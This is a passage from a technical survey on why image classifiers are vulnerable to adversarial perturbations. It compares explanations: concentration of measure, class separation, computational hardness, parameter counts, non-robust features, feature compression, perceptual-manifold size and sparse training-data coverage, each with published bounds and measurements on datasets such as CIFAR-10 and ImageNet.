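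These two results require the classifier to make some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped that requirement by measuring the distance to the classifier's decision boundary instead. They considered inputs in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1, and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread over the cube. A random member of the class is then either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

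$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof to correct a typing error in the exponent of the published statement. If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2, and at least 71% of each class is vulnerable at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. If U is 7 or more, the bound at this budget is negative and so guarantees nothing.

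Whether adversarial examples are unavoidable also depends on the norm. Suppose a classifier checks only whether the first value is above or below one half. Every point of the cube is within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of the decision boundary, but an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change the label of only about 6% of points, regardless of dimension. Shafahi and colleagues note that their guarantees for the cube are weak in the ℓ∞ norm and that counterexamples like this one rule out much stronger guarantees.

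Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption closer to real pictures. They supposed that a generative model produces each image from a list of d random Gaussian numbers, and that the model is smooth: changing the list by a distance t changes the image by at most L·t. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images within a distance η of a different label is at least

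$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

At η = 2L this share is 83%. After rescaling, the typical image has a norm of about √d, so a perturbation of 2L is relatively small when d is large and the model is smooth. The dimension in this theorem is that of the generator's input, so it could apply even if images form a surface of much lower dimension than the space of pixel arrays. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two accurate classifiers must share many of their adversarial perturbations, which may also explain why attacks transfer between networks.

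A person's labelling of every possible picture is also a classifier, so the last two theorems apply to people as well as networks. Either small perturbations also change what people see, or images do not meet the theorems' assumptions. Fawzi and colleagues make this point and conclude that, if human vision is robust, no smooth generator with a very high-dimensional input can describe natural images. But their theorem limits the norm of the perturbation, and a change with a small norm may still be easy to see.

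### Why random noise rarely finds the errors

Networks can cope well with random noise even when errors lie close to their inputs. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains this starting from a single input near a flat decision boundary. An attacker moves the input straight towards the boundary. Random noise of length r in n dimensions points mostly in other directions, so it moves the input towards or away from the boundary by only about r/√n. Noise must therefore be about √n times as long as the attack to have a similar effect, which is 55 times for CIFAR-10 and 388 times for ImageNet. The paper proves that the chance that noise of a given length crosses the boundary is exponentially small in the dimension, and it extends the result to curved boundaries and more general data.

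They also tested trained networks. For CIFAR-10, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes and attacked its test images. For each image on which an attack succeeded, they also tried 2,000 random perturbations. In the typical pair, attacks succeeded on 90% of images. Of these, 2.6% were misclassified at least once under random noise up to five times as long as the successful attack, and 41% under noise up to ten times as long. For a standard ImageNet network, attacks succeeded on 94% of images, and 2.5% of those were misclassified under noise up to ten times as long.

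If the boundary were flat, 2,000 random tries at ten times the attack's length should fool fewer than one CIFAR-10 image in 10,000, far fewer than observed. So either the boundaries of real networks must bend within that distance, or noise that strong must damage the picture itself. Still, Sutton and colleagues' main prediction holds, so testing with random noise can easily miss a weakness that an attacker finds at once. Adding noise during training did not significantly reduce vulnerability on CIFAR-10, and it lowered accuracy a lot.

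This framework explains how a nearby boundary can go unnoticed, but it does not prove that every classifier must have one. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds a general theory around a similar distinction. It defines the "escape energy" of a valid input as the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. It treats the share of inputs below a given escape energy separately from whether a particular attack can find a perturbation that reaches the boundary. The inevitability theorems concern only the share. The theory clarifies the question but favours neither answer, because it does not assume that data is concentrated and reports no measurements on images.

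### Images are not spread like points on a sphere

The main objection to the inevitability theorems is that real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved a version of the isoperimetric inequality that shows why this matters. For Gaussian data, a classifier with error rate μ must have at least the following share of inputs within an ℓ2 distance ε of an error, where s is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation:

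$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon/s\big)$$

If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, a classifier with 1% error would have at least 37% of images within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, the usual budget, of a misclassified image. If the values also rose and fell together, as they do when a whole scene gets brighter or darker, and this shared variation had a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation in the direction of overall brightness would be at least 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. A classifier that made all its errors on the darkest 1% of images would then have only 1.3% of images within the budget, even though the dimension is the same.

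Gilmer and colleagues found such a set for MNIST by placing a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, so that 1% of digits lay beyond it. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this set was 6.59, whereas an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So the geometry of MNIST would allow a classifier with a similar error rate to be much more robust.

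### Measurements on CIFAR-10

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a general method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They defined intrinsic robustness as the highest robust accuracy that any classifier with at least a given error rate could reach. To estimate it, they searched for a set that contains the required share of images but has as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget. A classifier that made its errors only in that set would reach the corresponding robust accuracy. Nobody can search all possible sets, so they searched only simple ones, using everything outside a collection of boxes for the ℓ∞ norm and unions of balls for ℓ2. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of samples and the number of boxes or balls grow together at suitable rates.

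If the search misses a better set, the true limit is higher than the estimate. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this method estimated intrinsic robustness at about 82%. Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces (all points on one side of a flat boundary) instead and raised the estimate to above 93%. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench at the same budget was 73.71% in April 2026, about 20 points lower. Concentration of the CIFAR-10 images therefore cannot account for most of the remaining failures.

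Fawzi and colleagues also found, in their own experiment, that a network was far more vulnerable than the theoretical limit requires. They trained a generator with 100 input numbers on CIFAR-10 and calculated that any classifier could be fooled on at least a quarter of the generated images by a perturbation of no more than 10% of the image's norm. When they tested an adversarially trained network, perturbations of 0.2%, one-fiftieth of that bound, were enough to fool it on a quarter of the images.

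Supporters of the inevitability view can reply that these measurements ignore the labels. The set with the fewest neighbours might contain, say, the darkest pictures of every class, whereas real classifiers make their errors on ambiguous pictures. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues for this reason that standard concentration does not give a realistic limit. The objection is fair, because the 93% figure describes a possible error set, not a classifier anyone could train. But it also implies that concentration alone is too weak to make adversarial examples inevitable, since any stricter limit has to come from how the classes are arranged.

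### When localized classes permit robustness

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. Their central condition is that nearly all images of a class lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension:

$$\mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C\,e^{-an}$$

Here S is the region, n is the dimension, and C and a are positive constants. Pal and colleagues call such a class concentrated, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it localized, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, with a rate a that depends on the perturbation budget.

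If a classifier assigns a ball of radius 1 to one class, the inputs that an attacker with budget ε cannot push out of it form a smaller ball of radius 1 − ε. In n = 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.01, the smaller ball has 0.99³⁰⁷² of the volume, or about four parts in a hundred trillion. Essentially all images would be vulnerable if they filled the larger ball evenly, but none would be if they all lay in the smaller ball. The same geometry therefore supports both the inevitability theorems and the possibility of robust classifiers, depending on where the images are.

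Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes are localized. For each class in three datasets (seeds, food and AI-generated pictures), they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and calculated its volume. They express this volume as e^(−λn) and report the rate λ. For the seed photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, λ averaged 0.80, which corresponds to about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the full cube's volume. At 96 by 96 pixels, λ averaged 2.91.

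When they put these volumes into Shafahi and colleagues' bound, it no longer guaranteed adversarial examples at realistic perturbation sizes. With λ = 0.80, the bound guarantees them only if the attacker may change pixel values by a root mean square of at least about half their range. Changes that large can turn most pictures nearly grey. The successful attacks in their experiments typically changed values by 1% of the range or less.

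The volumes are rough estimates because most classes had only a few hundred original pictures, which the researchers flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered to make at least 30,000 images per class. New photographs would probably enlarge the boxes. But even doubling a box's width in every direction lowers λ by only 0.69, which would not make the bound informative at realistic budgets.

Localization is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because two localized classes could still lie next to each other. Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition, strong concentration, also requires the regions of different classes to be far enough apart for the size of change the attacker can make. The separation of classes in real datasets is therefore central to the view that robust classifiers exist but networks do not learn them. High dimension can still make attacks easier in practice even when the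 theoretical bound rules nothing out. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks needed smaller changes per pixel as image resolution rose.

### Adding noise to restore the argument

Shafahi and colleagues anticipated the objection that images lie on a thin surface, where the density U is infinite. They suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which thickens the surface and makes U finite, though it may still be enormous. Noise of up to 8/255 in either direction covers about a sixteenth of each value's range, so the noisy versions of one CIFAR-10 image fill only about 16⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube. A class would need an astronomical number of very different images for their noisy versions to fill enough of the cube for the theorem to apply.

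A better version of the argument needs no assumption about how images are distributed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to noise added to a single picture. If the noise is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each value, and a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, then at least half of the copies must lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 of an error. By comparison, the noise itself has a length of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image. The result holds for every picture and every classifier with that error rate, but if a classifier mislabeled fewer noisy copies, the errors could be further away.

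## The case that robust classifiers exist but networks do not learn them

The view that robust classifiers exist but networks fail to learn them depends first on how far apart the classes are. If a valid picture of a cat and a valid picture of a dog were less than two perturbation budgets apart, an attacker could turn either one into the picture halfway between them, and no classifier could give that picture both labels.

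### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains images from some of ImageNet's classes. For each image, they found the nearest training image of a different class, using the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values between 0 and 1. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, excluding a few images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet that were duplicates or mostly noise.

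| Dataset | Budget ε | Two budgets | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images of different classes differ by 54 brightness levels in at least one pixel value, while twice the perturbation budget is only 16 levels. The budget for Restricted ImageNet is smaller than the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, but the dataset's classes would also be far enough apart at 4/255.

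Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes always allow a robust classifier. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define a score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\ \text{class } i)}{r}$$

and let the classifier choose the class with the lowest score. A valid image has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so its own class still has the lowest score. The scores are also smooth, because they never change faster than 1/r times the change in the image. (Mathematicians call the fastest rate at which a function can change its Lipschitz constant.) For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

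This classifier needs the distance from an input to every valid image of each class, and nobody has all the valid images. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which works only if each test image is close enough to a training image of its own class. The measurements show that images of other classes are far away, but a test image may be just as far from the training images of its own class.

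The measured distances are also upper limits on the distances between whole classes, since adding images can only reduce the smallest distance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that close pairs must be rare, because the test sets contain none. Finding none among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images implies that probably fewer than 3 in 10,000 new images come that close to a *training* image of another class. The number that come that close to a valid image of another class outside the dataset is unknown.

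Separation is also a weak property. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest of 3,072 differences, and two unrelated photographs nearly always have at least one large difference. Any finite set of distinct images is separated to some degree under any labelling, so the theorem would also guarantee a robust classifier for randomly labelled photographs. Separation removes one obstacle to robustness, but it doesn't show that anyone could learn the robust classifier from examples.

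### Smooth on the training images only

If a smooth and accurate classifier exists, trained networks might fail to learn it because they are not smooth enough. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring how fast each network's output changed near test images. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 426 for an ordinary network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 for the smoothest version of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the network's output under perturbation. Adversarial training made networks much smoother, but the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack was 93% on training images and 44% on test images. On Restricted ImageNet, where the perturbation budget was much smaller, the gap was only 8 points.

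Yang and colleagues concluded that current training methods generalize poorly and tried to improve them with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. For the smoothest TRADES network, dropout narrowed the robust generalization gap on CIFAR-10 from 43 points to 26. But robust test accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 52.3%, so about three-quarters of the narrowing came from lower robust accuracy on the training images. With plain adversarial training, dropout did not improve robust test accuracy.

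These results fit the coverage explanation equally well, because a robust classifier can exist and training can still miss it when there are too few examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) combines the two views. It places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and it stresses the importance of the amount of training data. The third explanation is a real rival to the coverage explanation only if there is a reason training would fail even with plenty of data.

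### Computational hardness

One possible reason is that finding a robust classifier takes too much computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, argue that data is probably not the bottleneck. Suppose a list of N candidate classifiers includes a perfectly robust one. A candidate that an attacker can fool on 1% of images passes a test on n random examples with probability 0.99ⁿ. With 2³⁰⁷² candidates, about 210,000 examples are enough that fewer than one such candidate is expected to pass. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of N, but the learner has to check the candidates one by one, which would take longer than the age of the universe.

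For large neural networks, this bound is no more useful than the PAC one, because the logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Bubeck and colleagues get a better bound by counting possible data distributions instead of networks, assuming that a generative network of limited size can approximate each class.

Their main result is a task on which a robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to determine it, but no efficient algorithm of a common type can find it. The two classes are far apart within a few hidden directions of a d-dimensional space. In all other directions the data is Gaussian noise, and even in the hidden directions many of its averages match those of a Gaussian. A simple linear rule classifies the data accurately but not robustly, and a learner has to find the hidden directions to become robust.

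The proof covers algorithms that use only averages over the data, each known to within some tolerance. Gradient descent is one of these, because the gradient is an average over examples. Bubeck and colleagues show that such an algorithm needs a number of averages exponential in d, even if each is exponentially precise. They also expect nearest neighbours to fail, though the proof does not cover it.

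Nobody has shown that the classes in photographs are hidden in this way. Adversarial training fits the CIFAR-10 training images robustly with ordinary computing power, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis. A flexible network could learn to be robust around each training example separately without finding the hidden directions. It would then fail on new images, so computational hardness would produce the same robust generalization gap as poor coverage.

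### The number of parameters

A network may also be too small to represent a smooth function that fits the data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if a function with p adjustable parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise allows, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits. Memorizing n labels takes about n parameters, but memorizing them smoothly takes about nd.

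The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L. In a space with concentration of measure, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it can't easily be +1 on one large set of inputs and −1 on another. The chance that it fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit.

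Bubeck and Sellke used this to estimate how large a robust ImageNet classifier must be, in a passage they call highly speculative. They assumed the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images and an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly 200,000 values in each image. Their estimate was 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the networks that researchers were then training robustly. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

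The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. With the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1K and the same effective dimension, it falls to between 1 and 10 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke cite a measured dimension of about 40 for ImageNet, which would lower the estimate to about 50 million, fewer than the networks of the time had. They warn that a tightly packed set of images can behave as if its dimension were higher, so 40 may be too low. On MNIST, their formula predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million.

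The law also has limits that a better estimate of dimension would not remove. It requires noisy labels, because without noise a small model might be able to represent a smooth, perfectly accurate classifier. It does not apply to a learner that stops before fitting the noise, which is consistent with Rice and colleagues' finding that robust test accuracy peaks partway through training. The law concerns only smoothness and training error, and a smooth network can still be wrong on new images.

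Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the concentration assumption and obtained a weaker bound, √(n/p), which lacks the factor d. The claim that robustness requires d times as many parameters therefore depends on how concentrated images are, and CIFAR-10 images appear to be only weakly concentrated.

The Lipschitz constant is also a poor measure of robustness for classifiers, because doubling all of a network's scores doubles the constant but changes no decision. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replaced it with the average distance from an image to the decision boundary. They again found that a classifier needs about nd parameters to fit noisy data while keeping this distance large. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had a larger average distance and higher test accuracy. However, the average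 can be large even when many images lie close to the boundary, so it is a better measure of typical robustness than of robust accuracy.

Where these laws apply, more data makes robustness harder to achieve for a network of fixed size, because n is in the numerator. Collecting more images would then help only if the network also grew.

### Networks of exponential size

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, accept Yang and colleagues' point that separated classes allow a smooth robust classifier, but argue that a network of practical size may be unable to represent it. They prove that a network with about Nd parameters can be robust on N separated training examples in d dimensions. But robustness on new examples can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even when a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly.

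Li and colleagues' proof uses a grid of points in d − 1 dimensions. They shift each point slightly up or down in one extra dimension and label it by the direction of the shift. An accurate classifier needs only the extra coordinate. But the shift is smaller than the attacker's budget, so an attacker can reverse it, and a robust classifier has to label each grid position separately. The number of positions grows exponentially with the dimension, as in the covering count. Because the proof allows every possible pattern of labels, only an enormous network can store the hardest patterns.

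If the data lies on a surface of intrinsic dimension k, the required size is exponential in k instead of d. This is a large reduction for images, but this version of the theorem covers only attacks that stay on the surface, and most perturbations that fool real networks probably move images off it.

Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks have low robust accuracy because of limited expressive power rather than poor training algorithms. However, a network of any size would also fail on their example if it had too little data. If the labels follow no pattern, a learner can know the label of a grid position only by seeing an example there, so it would need about as many training examples as grid positions. The example therefore illustrates the problem of covering the input space with data as much as it illustrates limited expressive power. It also uses the worst possible arrangement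 of labels, while real labels follow patterns, such as nearly all images close to a picture of a truck also being pictures of trucks.

### Features that are predictive but fragile

Ordinary training might miss a robust classifier for a simpler reason, which is that it rewards accuracy and nothing else. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful but non-robust if

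$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

A non-robust feature agrees with the label on average, but an attacker can make it disagree. Training only for accuracy still favors classifiers that use it.

To show that such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They chose a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that a person would still see as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, the same method gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

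The perturbations might also have slightly strengthened visible features, which would make this result less striking. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a version that assigned the new labels by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. Visible features then consistently indicated the wrong class, so relying on them would lower accuracy on ordinary images. Networks trained on this data still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

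In a companion experiment, they altered the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness. Shared fragile features also help explain why attacks transfer between networks. Network designs that learned more from the mislabelled images were easier to fool with attacks computed on the original network.

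This is the clearest case of a failure that more data would not fix. Non-robust features do predict the labels of new images, so an ordinary network would keep using them however many images it saw. The explanation works less well for adversarial training, which penalizes these features at every training image, because it does not account for why the penalty succeeds on the training images but fails on so many test images.

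Not all adversarial examples are of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to the particular weights of one network.

### Feature compression

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024; published at ICLR 2026) attribute adversarial fragility to the network rather than the data. They argue that a network often uses only a small part of a feature that would be robust if the network used all of it.

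Gao and colleagues' simplest model has d classes in d dimensions, each consisting of one random point with Gaussian coordinates. Any two points lie about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that chooses the nearest point withstands any perturbation shorter than half that distance, or about 39 when d is 3,072. They compare this classifier with a linear network that outputs 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. To output 0 at the other d − 1 points, the weights for a class must be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves only one possible direction. The class's own point has a length of about √d, but its component in that direction has a length of only about 1. An attacker can cancel this component with a perturbation whose size does not grow with d, so the network has only about 1/√d of the best possible robustness.

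More generally, the best classifier responds to movement straight towards the nearest image of another class. If the network's scores change fastest at an angle θ to that line, an attacker can follow the network's direction and move only about cos θ times as far as the best classifier would require. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so cos θ can be very small.

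Gao and colleagues tested the theory on linear networks with 12-dimensional inputs and two classes. In 18 runs that reached perfect training accuracy and matched the theory's assumptions about the weights, the networks averaged 36% of the best possible robustness, compared with the predicted 33%. They also report a good match for ImageNet networks.

In this model the network could represent a robust classifier, because choosing the nearest point is a linear rule, but it does not learn one. The requirement that its outputs be exactly 1 and 0 prevents it. However, the model has one point per class and no new images to generalize to, and the theorems do not cover adversarial training, which should turn the network's scores towards the robust direction. The theorems may explain why ordinary networks are fragile without identifying the "root cause" of the fragility that remains after adversarial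 training. Stevinson (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, proposes a related mechanism, in which a network packs many features into too few internal dimensions, so they overlap and interfere. Stevinson presents it as a complement to explanations based on the data.

### Perceptual manifolds

All of these arguments concern what happens close to valid images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked instead at everything a network would accept as a member of a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for class c as the set of inputs to which it gives that class a probability above a threshold p₀:

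$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\,\}$$

Here D is the ambient dimension, and the threshold was 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. The set includes any image that meets the condition, even one that looks like static to a person.

They sampled this set by starting from random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then changed the image step by step to raise the probability of class c, clipping pixel values to the valid range, until that probability passed the threshold. They collected up to a million samples per class and measured dimension in two ways.

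The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the principal directions of variation, it is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 50. The two-nearest-neighbour method uses the distances from each sample to its closest and second-closest neighbours. On a surface of dimension d, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ^(−d), so in high dimensions the two distances are nearly equal. This method underestimates the dimension when there are too few samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

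| Class regions of | Ambient dimension | Participation ratio | Two-neighbour estimate | Natural images (same measures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 and 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 or more | about 10 and 24 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured | about 20 |
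| CLIP at full size | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 and 45 |

CLIP is a network that learned to match images with captions instead of fixed labels. For CLIP, the region for a given text consists of inputs that match the text much more strongly than natural photographs do. The region for a string of random letters was about as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues argue that regions this large must come close to every image. They illustrate this with a toy model in which a class region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the cube of possible images. The expected squared ℓ2 distance from a random image to it is approximately

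$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. For CIFAR-10 it falls from 509 at d = 20 to 2 at d = 3,060. The second term is the distance still to cover, within the ellipsoid's own dimensions, to reach its edge. In their simulations the total fell from about 500 to about 50. Two random images have an expected squared distance of 512.

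They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to just over 70%. More robust networks had class regions that were lower in dimension and further from random noise. They found the same pattern across a group of ImageNet networks. Most samples from these regions looked like noise to a person, but some from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks were recognizable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, these included deer, dogs and horses, from regions with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. But even in robust networks, the regions' main directions of variation matched those of natural images little better than chance.

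### Whether large regions cause fragility

The participation ratio measures how the sampled images spread out, which depends partly on where the sampler started. It differs from the strict dimension of a class region. If a network's output changes continuously with its input, every image in the region has a small ball of other members around it, so the region has all D dimensions. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and 131,000 at ImageNet's. The figures for the standard networks are almost the same, which suggests that the sampler barely had to change the noise before the network became confident. Dimension and distance are therefore not independent measurements, and the correlation between them is partly built into the method.

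The threshold also complicates the comparison. Standard CIFAR-10 networks often assign their answers a probability of 95% or more, while robust ones typically assign 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly. A 90% threshold therefore excludes most natural images from a robust network's class regions but includes most of them for a standard network. Some of the decline in dimension may reflect the robust networks' lower confidence.

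Distances in the toy model are much larger than the perturbations used in real attacks. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has a squared ℓ2 length of at most 3, while the distance in the simulations is still about 50 even at full dimension. The model shows that larger regions lie closer, but it does not fully explain why real regions lie as close as they do. Real class regions are probably not shaped like random ellipsoids, because the distances measured for standard networks are much smaller than the model's.

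A correlation across 18 networks also cannot show that large regions cause fragility. Adversarial training may produce both robustness and smaller regions, with neither causing the other. The networks also differed in design, training method and training data, and some of the strongest networks on RobustBench were trained on many artificially generated images. None had been trained specifically to shrink its class regions, so the comparison does not show whether doing so would make a network more robust.

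Scarce data could explain why the regions are so large. Training images provide information about how to classify trucks and frogs but almost none about the rest of the cube, where a network may become confident without justification. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that adding generated images to the training set works by bringing the class regions closer to the real data. If so, the regions are large because the training data covers the cube poorly, and the perceptual-manifold account describes the same failure as the coverage explanation. But the amount of data cannot be the only factor, because adversarial training changes a network's regions without adding new photographs. Measuring the class regions of the same network after training it by the same method on increasing numbers of images would show how much of their size comes from scarcity.

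## Does distance from the training images predict failure?

The coverage explanation predicts that attacks succeed more often on test images that lie far from all training images. Neither concentration of measure nor a general reliance on fragile features gives a reason to expect this pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction on several datasets of small images.

### Measuring distance in a network's features

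Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to how alike two photographs are, because moving a truck slightly to the left changes thousands of values. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared images by their features, the numbers that a network computes in one of its last layers, shortly before it picks a class. If h(x) is the list of features for a test image x, and x₍₁₎ to x₍₅₎ are the five training images with the closest features, the distance from x to the training set is

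$$D(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \big\|h(x) - h(x_{(i)})\big\|_2$$

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked the adversarially trained networks released by Mądry and colleagues. They trained a third network themselves on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and counted it as a success if the perturbation stayed within the size limit used in training. They attacked only images that the network classified correctly, sorted these into bins by distance from the training images, and calculated the success rate in each bin.

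Attacks tended to succeed more often as distance from the training images grew on all three datasets. Most MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test images lay close to the training set and resisted attack, while on CIFAR-10 robustness declined gradually with distance. The trend was similar for features from an ordinary network and from an adversarially trained one. It also appeared on German traffic signs, and on CIFAR-10 when distance was averaged over 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours instead of five. In their survey, Xiong and colleagues cite several other works that found adversarial examples mostly in regions where training data is sparse.

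### Comparing whole datasets

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each dataset's test images, as a group, differ from its training images. They compressed the features to a few dimensions, estimated the densities of the training and test images there, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two densities, which is zero when they are identical.

| | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
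|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, adversarially trained features | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.571 |
| Divergence, ordinary features | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.143 |
| Average distance to the training set (normalized) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Attack success on correctly classified images | 6.4% | 9.7% | 37.9% |
| Clean accuracy | 86.1% | 98.2% | 87.0% |
| ℓ∞ budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.031 |

Attack success rises with divergence, but there are only three datasets and the attack budgets differ. Fashion-MNIST looks more robust than MNIST partly because its attacker had a third of the budget. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) used the MNIST settings on Fashion-MNIST and measured a robust accuracy of 65.3%, compared with the 89.3% they cite for MNIST. This result also weakens Zhang and colleagues' argument against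 difficulty as the explanation, which is that Fashion-MNIST is harder to classify than MNIST but easier to defend.

The CIFAR-10 divergence is also hard to interpret because the dataset's test images were randomly selected from the same collection as its training images, so the two sets do not differ systematically. The estimate can still show a divergence because the network has fitted the training images and therefore represents them differently from new ones. The estimate falls from 0.571 with features from the adversarially trained network to 0.143 with features from an ordinary one, which suggests that much of the larger figure reflects how the adversarially trained network overfits rather than a difference between the photographs themselves.

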